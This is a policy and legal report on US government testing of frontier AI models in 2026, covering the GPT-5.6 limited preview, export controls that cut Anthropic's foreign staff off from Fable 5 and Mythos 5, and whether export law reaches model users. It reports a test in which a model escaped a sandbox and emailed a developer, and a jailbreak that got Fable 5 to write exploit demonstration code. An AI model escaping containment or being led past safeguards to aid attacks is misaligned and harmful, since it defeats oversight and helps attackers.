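# Government Testing and Control of Frontier AI Models: Conflicts of Interest and Developers' Access to Their Own Systems

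## What is a government review of an AI model, and who uses the model before it is released?

In a government review of an AI model, a state body tests the model before or after release, and this testing can affect who gets access to it. This report covers reviews of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A frontier model's developer is the company that trains it and controls access to it. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A small unit of the US Commerce Department tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work.

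In June 2026 the US government went beyond testing and began to decide who could use particular models. It asked OpenAI to limit a new model to about 20 customers, and it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two other models. The order to Anthropic raised the question of whether a developer's staff should keep using a model while a government examines it. A staff restriction is any rule that limits which employees may use a model or what they may use it for. Whether such a restriction makes sense depends a good deal on who has the model before release and what they are doing with it.

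### From the end of training to the public

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which together with the architecture make up the working model. The researchers who trained it are the first people able to run it. They usually start before training ends, running intermediate versions to check whether training is going well. After the main training run, they train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Those refusals, plus the filters and monitoring the developer adds, are the model's safeguards. So for a while the researchers work with a model whose safeguards are partial or missing.

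Other employees use the model next. Security staff attack it to find weak points, engineers write code with it, and product teams build the service that customers will eventually see. The developer can also use the model as an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent can work on the company's own machines and even on the code for the next model. These are all examples of internal deployment, which is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the public has it. Internal deployment begins without a launch, and outsiders often learn of it late or never.

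Staff have a model so early mainly because nobody can measure it, write its safeguards or set its price without running it. The company also has a commercial reason, since a model that writes better code is useful to its developer as soon as it works.

A developer's staff can have a model long before the public does. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) gives the dates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The press learned of it at the end of March 2026, and Anthropic described it publicly on 7 April. Ordinary customers first got a version of it, Fable 5, with extra safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic's staff had the model before the announcement, so they had it more than nine weeks before those customers got a version. In one of the company's tests, testers asked the model to try to break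 out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It got out and then emailed one of its developers to tell him so. The account is Anthropic's own, but it illustrates that a model can do the things a reviewer worries about while it is still inside the company.

Outside testers, government testers and selected customers get access after the developer's staff, in no fixed order and often at the same time. Government testers may receive a model with fewer safeguards than the public ever will. Developers frequently give them models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This makes sense if the aim is to learn what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

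Selected customers, whom both companies and officials call "trusted partners", get the model early for a particular purpose. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to an initial group of 20 organisations, later 150, so that they could find security flaws in their own systems before attackers did. These customers use the model as a service and do not receive the weights. The public gets access last, normally through the same kind of service. A few developers publish the weights, which makes release nearly irreversible. Forrest points out that action taken after release may not work on an open-source model.

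### What the US government does

The Biden administration set up the Commerce Department's testing unit in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The unit made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated both to fit the current administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five as all the major American frontier developers, which leaves out Meta.

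Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and specialists from other agencies can take part. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The developer receives information from the tests. The NIST announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and does not mention any power to stop a launch. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware notes, and bills to give it one have not passed.

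The second piece is an executive order from the White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to PBS, President Trump had planned to sign it in front of industry executives on 21 May, but cancelled because he disliked the draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a version without ceremony on 2 June. The order does three things that matter here.

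- It tells several agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- It tells the same agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early.
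- It denies that any of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

In the order, the 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release, which may come weeks later. The order does not treat internal deployment as a release, and it sets no rule for a developer's own employees. It mentions insider risk once, among the conditions on the government's access, and the natural reading is that this condition protects the developer's model from people on the government's side.

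The order also shows that a state can have several roles in relation to the same model. As a tester, the state runs the model to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. As a gatekeeper, it decides, or helps decide, who may use the model and from when. As a customer, it wants the model for its own work, such as defending federal computer systems. As a promoter, it wants the country's developers to grow quickly and stay ahead of foreign rivals. The order gives the NSA and its partner agencies work as testers and gatekeepers, tells officials to ease access to covered models for agencies and critical infrastructure, and opens by stating that the government will not "stifle" the industry with burdensome regulation.

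### GPT-5.6: a review that held back customers

The first big test of the new approach came before the framework existed. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company's next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for that, according to two unnamed people cited by The Information. One of them said Altman thought this was the quickest path to a wide release. A day later, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing one unnamed source, attributed the request to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios wrote that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

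The preview opened on Friday 26 June to about 20 companies. It is not entirely clear how much say the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer. The Associated Press story in AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), also describes the customers as approved by the administration. If Quartz reported the memo accurately, it suggests that OpenAI needed officials' consent for each customer, rather than just telling them who was on the list.

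OpenAI complied but said it did not want this sort of process to become "the long-term default". Over the next few days, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions on the spot, according to Axios reporting relayed by Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. On Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly that Thursday, and it immediately opened the preview to partners outside the United States.

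News of the government's clearance appeared on 8 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, attributes the decision to the Commerce Department. The AFP story in Geo News, *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026), bases the claim on an Axios report that relied on one unnamed source, and says AFP had asked OpenAI, the White House and the Commerce Department for comment. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

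Some of OpenAI's own staff were certainly using GPT-5.6 during those thirteen days. OpenAI said it had spent several weeks attacking and hardening the model before the preview and would keep testing during it, which requires access. Altman also briefed employees twice on the launch plan. No known report covers how many employees had the model, whether they used it for ordinary work or only for testing, or what OpenAI's internal agents were doing with it. The reported request concerned customers, and internal deployment most likely continued as before. However, this is an inference from the lack of reporting, and a private understanding between OpenAI and the White House would look the same from outside.

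### Was it voluntary?

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Critics see less difference between the two. The Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's models on 12 June, two weeks before OpenAI's preview, so any developer asked to cooperate after that date knew the government could use such controls instead. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, argues that the separate steps together amount to a licence in practice. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, described the situation as "No law. No process. No oversight."

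HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm that advises companies using AI and has no obvious political stake, shares this doubt. It says the real question for industry is how voluntary the review is. But the order itself denies that the review is mandatory, and no public document compelled OpenAI to do anything. The Center for American Progress is sure that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment. This is plausible, but the center's evidence is mostly the sequence of events. The GPT-5.6 case can fairly be described as a request that OpenAI could lawfully refuse but had strong reasons to accept.

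Clear published rules would settle part of the argument, and the framework was the obvious place for them. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It did not release the text, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it would not disclose who had read the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers largely missed the preview that big companies got.

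Secrecy is defensible for the benchmarks, since a published test is easier to train for and attackers could learn from it what to look for. It is much harder to justify for the terms of access, and the order requires only the benchmarking to be classified. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. As of early December, there is no known report of its release.

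### What changed in the autumn

The government made no binding rule in the autumn on who may use a model. On 29 September Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute and puts no duty on companies. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had begun to answer informally to the White House. In early October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend what the government should do.

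Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document is not legally binding and names no agency to supervise it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the flexibility but objects that companies still cannot tell when the government may step in, or with what tools. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House and the companies set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the internal team and outside auditor, and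 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

Unlike the June order, these controls apply inside the company before release. They govern how the model behaves, for instance whether it gets into computer systems it should not touch, but not which employees may use it.

Congress may go further. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is reworking her bill, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would put one kind of internal deployment under federal law. The bill's Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

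## What happened when the United States barred a developer's foreign staff from its own models?

From 12 June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence from the US Commerce Department before any foreign person could use two of its models, which cut off its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed, loosened and withdrew the rule in three letters over 18 days. Much of the evidence about his reasons comes from unnamed officials or from Anthropic.

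The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the early-access programme that began with Mythos Preview.

### The Amazon report

The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the days after its launch. They found what they described as a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Their prompts got the model to point out security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

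Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and the government then learned of it more or less by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources familiar with Amazon, who said that chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else. The officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

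Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make Amazon's involvement less accidental. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It reran the tasks from the Amazon report on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat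 overstated.

Those tests call for some caution because Anthropic ran them itself and picked Moussouris as a reviewer. The comparison indicates that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 was nothing special, but someone using the same method might have got further. Officials insisted that the bypass opened up dangerous capabilities. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. A US official said the government ran its own tests, but did not describe the results.

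### The letter of 12 June

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened that Friday. Administration officials told reporters that they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI and a frequent critic of the company, wrote on X that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern time and was given 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no details. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and had heard no objection.

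Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 pm, users had lost access to both models.

Accounts differ on whether the 90-minute deadline came before or after the letter. Axios, and Herrera and Nolan, put the deadline first. The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, and some later summaries follow that version. The first version is better supported because it includes a time of day given by someone at the company. Anthropic missed the deadline in either version, since the models went offline nine hours after the call and more than four hours after the letter.

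The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* carries the Bloomberg story. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to a "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* describes the penalties as "financial and civil", but Bloomberg's wording comes from the letter.

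The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees because of the phrase "including deemed export". A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, such as an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa. The rules treat the release as an export to that person's country.

The order was slightly narrower than the ban on "foreign nationals" that Anthropic and most of the press described. The letter used the definition in the export regulations, which excludes lawful permanent residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. A French researcher with a green card could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, while a French colleague on a temporary visa could not. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reported on the first night that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign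 nationals. There is no public figure for how many of them the order covered.

Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, saying that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Lutnick may have wanted this outcome. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's account of two phone calls that day. In the first, Lutnick, acting on President Trump's direction, warned Amodei that the letter was coming. After reading it, Amodei realised the models would have to go offline and called back, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

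If the official is right, the government wanted the models gone and used export controls because they were quick and available. Export controls restrict access by nationality, so they also barred the developer's foreign staff.

### Why did the government act?

Lutnick's letter cited a rule about technology that could end up with foreign military intelligence services. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the concern was China and Russia in particular. Lutnick did not explain what such a service would do with the models or why the risk was urgent that Friday. Whether the cited laws reach this far is disputed.

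Officials gave reporters more reasons, mostly anonymously. One told Axios that Commerce had acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic would not pause. The same official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This second reason is separate from the first, because even if repairing the safeguard resolved the jailbreak concern, the government would still need time to patch its own computers against models of this kind.

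In the later letters, as reported, Lutnick justified lifting the controls by citing Anthropic's safeguards and promises, and did not mention the hardening of federal systems. The government may have quietly finished that work or dropped the condition, or the official may have been giving a personal view.

Some of the distrust predated the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the Amazon report gave officials an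 occasion for controls that part of the government already wanted.

Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic told the outlet that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. The claim about a China-linked group should therefore be given little weight.

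Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, the company had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed use for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had worked briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the controls were a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that a prompt fix or pause would have prevented the episode.

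Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, gave the only detailed official defence under his own name. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told a House committee in July, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

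None of these reasons has much to do with Anthropic's employees. The jailbreak mattered because it might let an outsider get past the safeguards, but some Anthropic staff work with models that have few safeguards or none. The worry about foreign intelligence services could in principle apply to an employee, who might pass on the weights or the model's output. But no official in the reported statements accuses an Anthropic employee of anything or claims that the company's foreign staff were a particular risk.

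### Did Anthropic's American staff keep access?

The sources do not establish whether Anthropic's American employees also lost access to the models. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut them off. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it was disabling the models "for all our customers", which leaves out employees, but further down it wrote that it was removing access "for all users", which could include them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a global suspension that also kept foreign employees from the models, but does not mention American employees.

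At least some American staff probably went on using the models. Anthropic's reason for a total shutdown was that it could not check customers' nationality. But US employers have to verify that each new hire may work in the country, so the company already had records that would help it tell its American staff from its foreign staff. It also spent the next two weeks reviewing the Amazon report and developing a fix with the government, which would have been difficult if nobody could run Fable 5. This is an inference, though, and a cautious legal department might have closed the models to everyone for the first few days, or allowed only a small repair team to use them.

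It is also unclear how Anthropic enforced the rule against its foreign staff. Axios reported that employees felt the effects immediately, because many foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs. Anthropic could have applied for licences for these workers, but the published accounts do not say whether it did.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts at the time, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, took a larger part as the talks became more technical. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its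 first changes inadequate and asked for more.

Lutnick's second letter, on Friday 26 June, eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the main clause, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to "Anthropic's foreign national employees". The annex named more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported, and left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

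As a result, for the next four days Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. Lutnick's distinction is understandable for customers, because Mythos 5 went to a short list of known organisations while Fable 5 was for the general public, but that reasoning doesn't apply to employees, who are the same people whichever version they use. Most likely, the government was negotiating over the two products one at a time and wasn't thinking much about staff.

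The third letter, on 30 June, lifted the rest. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes it as ending the licence requirement for both models, deemed exports included. Lutnick based the decision on three commitments from Anthropic, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models
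- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane, a law firm, objects that the letter sets no criteria for bringing it back and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm isn't neutral, because it represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order and dropped the case once access returned. But its complaint about missing criteria is consistent with the passages it quotes from the letter.

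Anthropic published its own, longer account of what it had agreed to. It had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, and said this blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. CAISI tested the fix. Fable 5 now refuses more harmless coding requests as a result. The fix targeted one known technique, so it was much narrower than the reported demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass.

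The company also made four commitments. It will give government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication. It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research. It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores higher the more it adds to what existing tools can do, the more kinds of attack it works for, the less effort it takes to use, and the easier it is to find.

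Neither Lutnick's three conditions nor Anthropic's four commitments mention foreign employees. The government settled for earlier access and more information, without any lasting limit on who may work with the models. This suggests that foreign staff were not an important part of the original concern. However, the full terms are not public, and there may be a private understanding about vetting.

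Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence for Mythos 5 for 14 days, from 12 to 26 June, and for Fable 5 for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. These figures measure how long the rule was in force. Employees may have waited somewhat longer for their accounts to work again, and customers did wait longer for Fable 5, which came back on 1 July. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) mistakenly puts the second letter "one week" after the first, though the firm's own dates are two weeks apart.

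### An earlier plan to bar foreign staff

Before the letter, administration officials had floated a ban on access to frontier models for foreign employees at all US developers, according to a report by The Information cited in Just Security. Objections from industry reportedly kept the ban out of the executive order of 2 June. This account comes from one outlet and leaves open who proposed the ban, how seriously, and whether any draft of the order contained it.

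The evidence mildly suggests that the letter of 12 June was not another way of pursuing the same plan, although people in the industry feared a crackdown on foreign talent when they saw it, according to The Information. By one official's account, Lutnick wanted the models offline for everybody, and when he started to relax the rule, Anthropic's foreign employees were in the first group he let back in. If he had been trying to get foreigners out of AI companies, he would probably have let them back last.

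Another part of the government was taking a less restrictive approach. About a week before the letter, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, which can include vetting personnel. A company that can vet its foreign employees has less need to exclude them. Just Security argues for expanding this approach.

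Commerce still has the power Lutnick used. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him on 18 June what evidence he had, what warning Anthropic had received, and whether Commerce had sent or planned to send similar letters to other developers. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release. At the July hearing, a member asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

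## Does export law let a government decide which employees may use a model?

US export law gives the Commerce Department a fairly strong claim to decide which foreign employees may handle a model's weights or read its unpublished code, but a weak one over those who only send prompts. The rule the department used does not cover American citizens or permanent residents. There is no known court ruling on how these rules apply to an AI model, so the answer rests on the text of the rules, past guidance from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the opinions of outside lawyers.

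### How reading code in California can be an export

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and "technology". Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the drawings for a machine. It can be intangible, so explaining the drawings aloud can count as transferring technology, just as handing them over can.

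A company's lawyers have to answer four questions to find out whether it needs a licence to show something to a foreign employee in the United States.

1. Is it technology or source code? Source code is the human-readable instructions that a programmer writes. Object code, the version that a computer runs, is outside the deemed-export rule.
2. Does the company "release" it? A release has to reveal the technology to the employee.
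3. Is the employee a foreign person? As in the order to Anthropic, this includes staff on temporary visas but not those with green cards.
4. Would the company need a licence to send the same thing to her country? The rule assigns the release to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in India who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canada.

An engineer who studies a secret design in San Francisco can rebuild it abroad without shipping anything that customs officers could stop. The law therefore applies when she learns the design.

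### The weights, the code and the prompt

Suppose three Anthropic employees in San Francisco hold temporary visas. One moves the weights of Fable 5 between servers, another maintains the code that trained it, and the third works in marketing and types questions into it.

The rule fits well when an employee has the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model, with no safeguards beyond those trained into it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to them is probably a release.

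Even here Commerce would face some difficulty. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), although Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both describe it as rescinded earlier. So in June the control on weights was still legally in place but unenforced, and Lutnick relied on other powers.

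A developer could also argue that the deemed-export rule does not cover weights because they resemble object code, since they are long strings of numbers that a computer runs and no person can read. The argument would probably fail, because the Diffusion Rule listed weights under technology and not under software, but a court might take it seriously.

The rule most clearly applies to the employee who maintains the training code, because it expressly covers source code and Anthropic has not published this code. But Lutnick's order may not have covered her work. He imposed the licence requirement on the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", and it is doubtful whether the code that produces a model is part of the model, so she could perhaps have kept reading the code throughout June.

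The marketing employee is the hard case for Commerce because she only sends text to a server and gets text back, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. Three pieces of BIS's own law and guidance suggest that Anthropic has released nothing to her.

In a 2016 rule, BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal anything. So a company has not released a controlled file to employees who could look at it but haven't. The marketing employee's case is even further from a release, because she can't open the weights.

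The deemed export rule excludes object code, which supports the same conclusion. A company may give a foreign employee in the United States a compiled program to run without making a deemed export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct something like its source code. The marketing employee has less access than that, because the program stays on Anthropic's servers.

BIS also issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown summarises them as holding that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on the opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June. Commerce could reply that BIS wrote them with rented computing power and ordinary business software in mind, and that a model which writes attack code gives its user much more than those do. That is a reasonable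 argument for issuing new guidance, but it does little to justify punishing a company that followed the existing opinions.

Many real employees fall between these three. A researcher may be allowed to start a training run but not to copy the resulting weights. Under the 2016 rule, the weights are probably not released to her until she can see them. If so, a developer can reduce the number of licences it needs by tightening permissions, which it already has security reasons to do.

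The deemed-export rule does not apply to an employee in a London office, so the question is whether anything controlled left the United States. Sending her the weights would clearly be an export. If she only sends prompts, the weights stay in the United States, and Anthropic's main defence is the cloud opinions.

### The authorities in the letter

An is-informed letter lets BIS act without publishing a regulation, as it usually would. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, to stop sales to particular Chinese buyers with possible links to weapons programmes. Public rules have often followed. Using such a letter to cover every foreign person in the world was new, as was applying one to a model.

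One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited, the regulation 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis in the public record for finding such a risk. The firm objects to using a risk about particular countries to justify a licence requirement for everybody.

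Commerce might answer that Chinese intelligence officers can sign up through Canadian or French accounts, so a ban on a few nationalities would not keep all of them out. This argument has some force for the general public but much less for Anthropic's employees, because the company has interviewed them, holds copies of their documents and can log what they do.

The regulation's coverage also has a gap, because it applies only to items already subject to the EAR. Weights on an American server very probably meet that condition, but BIS earlier took the view that access to a model as a service does not, and the regulation does not bring such access under the EAR.

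The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, but the difficulty here is procedural. In their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked (question 2) whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process in 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what entitled it to skip that process.

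At the July hearing, Kessler defended the lack of an interagency review. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He may well be right about is-informed letters in general, but the members had asked about the separate process for identifying an emerging technology, which his reported answer does not address. The lack of that process is a serious problem if Commerce needs the statute to support the order, but it may not matter if the regulation is enough by itself.

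### The best case for Commerce

Rozenshtein, who used to advise the Justice Department on national security law, thought there was at least a "facially plausible" framework for the order. Tech Policy Press adds that the encryption disputes of the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code as an export. Commerce therefore only has to show that using a model remotely is close enough to receiving it.

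The most direct argument for this relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way. If enough prompts can reproduce much of what a model does, Commerce could say that letting someone prompt the model gradually releases the technology.

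Harvard Law Review replies that distillation is still only potential access, and that object code carries a similar risk without counting as a release. The second point is stronger, since Anthropic says that distillation has happened, which somewhat weakens the first. Still, the risk of distillation supports limits on the volume of queries more than limits on nationality. It is a particularly weak reason to restrict staff, since an employee would have to send an enormous number of queries through systems that her employer monitors.

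Rozenshtein raises a cleverer theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's answer rather than the model. If a model writes out information needed to build or use a controlled cyberattack tool, that answer may be technology. This avoids the problem of release, because the user has certainly received the answer. On this theory, a foreign employee could receive a deemed export during ordinary work.

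The theory does not easily support the order Lutnick wrote. He named the models but no category of answer, and Mayer Brown points out that he never identified the controlled items for which the models were supposedly necessary. The firm also notes that the regulations say "required" where the statute says "necessary", so Commerce would have to meet the wording of its own regulations as well. Most of the models' answers also have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein says a total ban would have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do so.

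The people most likely to receive dangerous answers from a model are the security staff who test it with its safeguards reduced, because producing such answers is their job. A rule about outputs would therefore have the awkward result of requiring licences for the foreign testers who find and repair jailbreaks, but not for a marketing employee.

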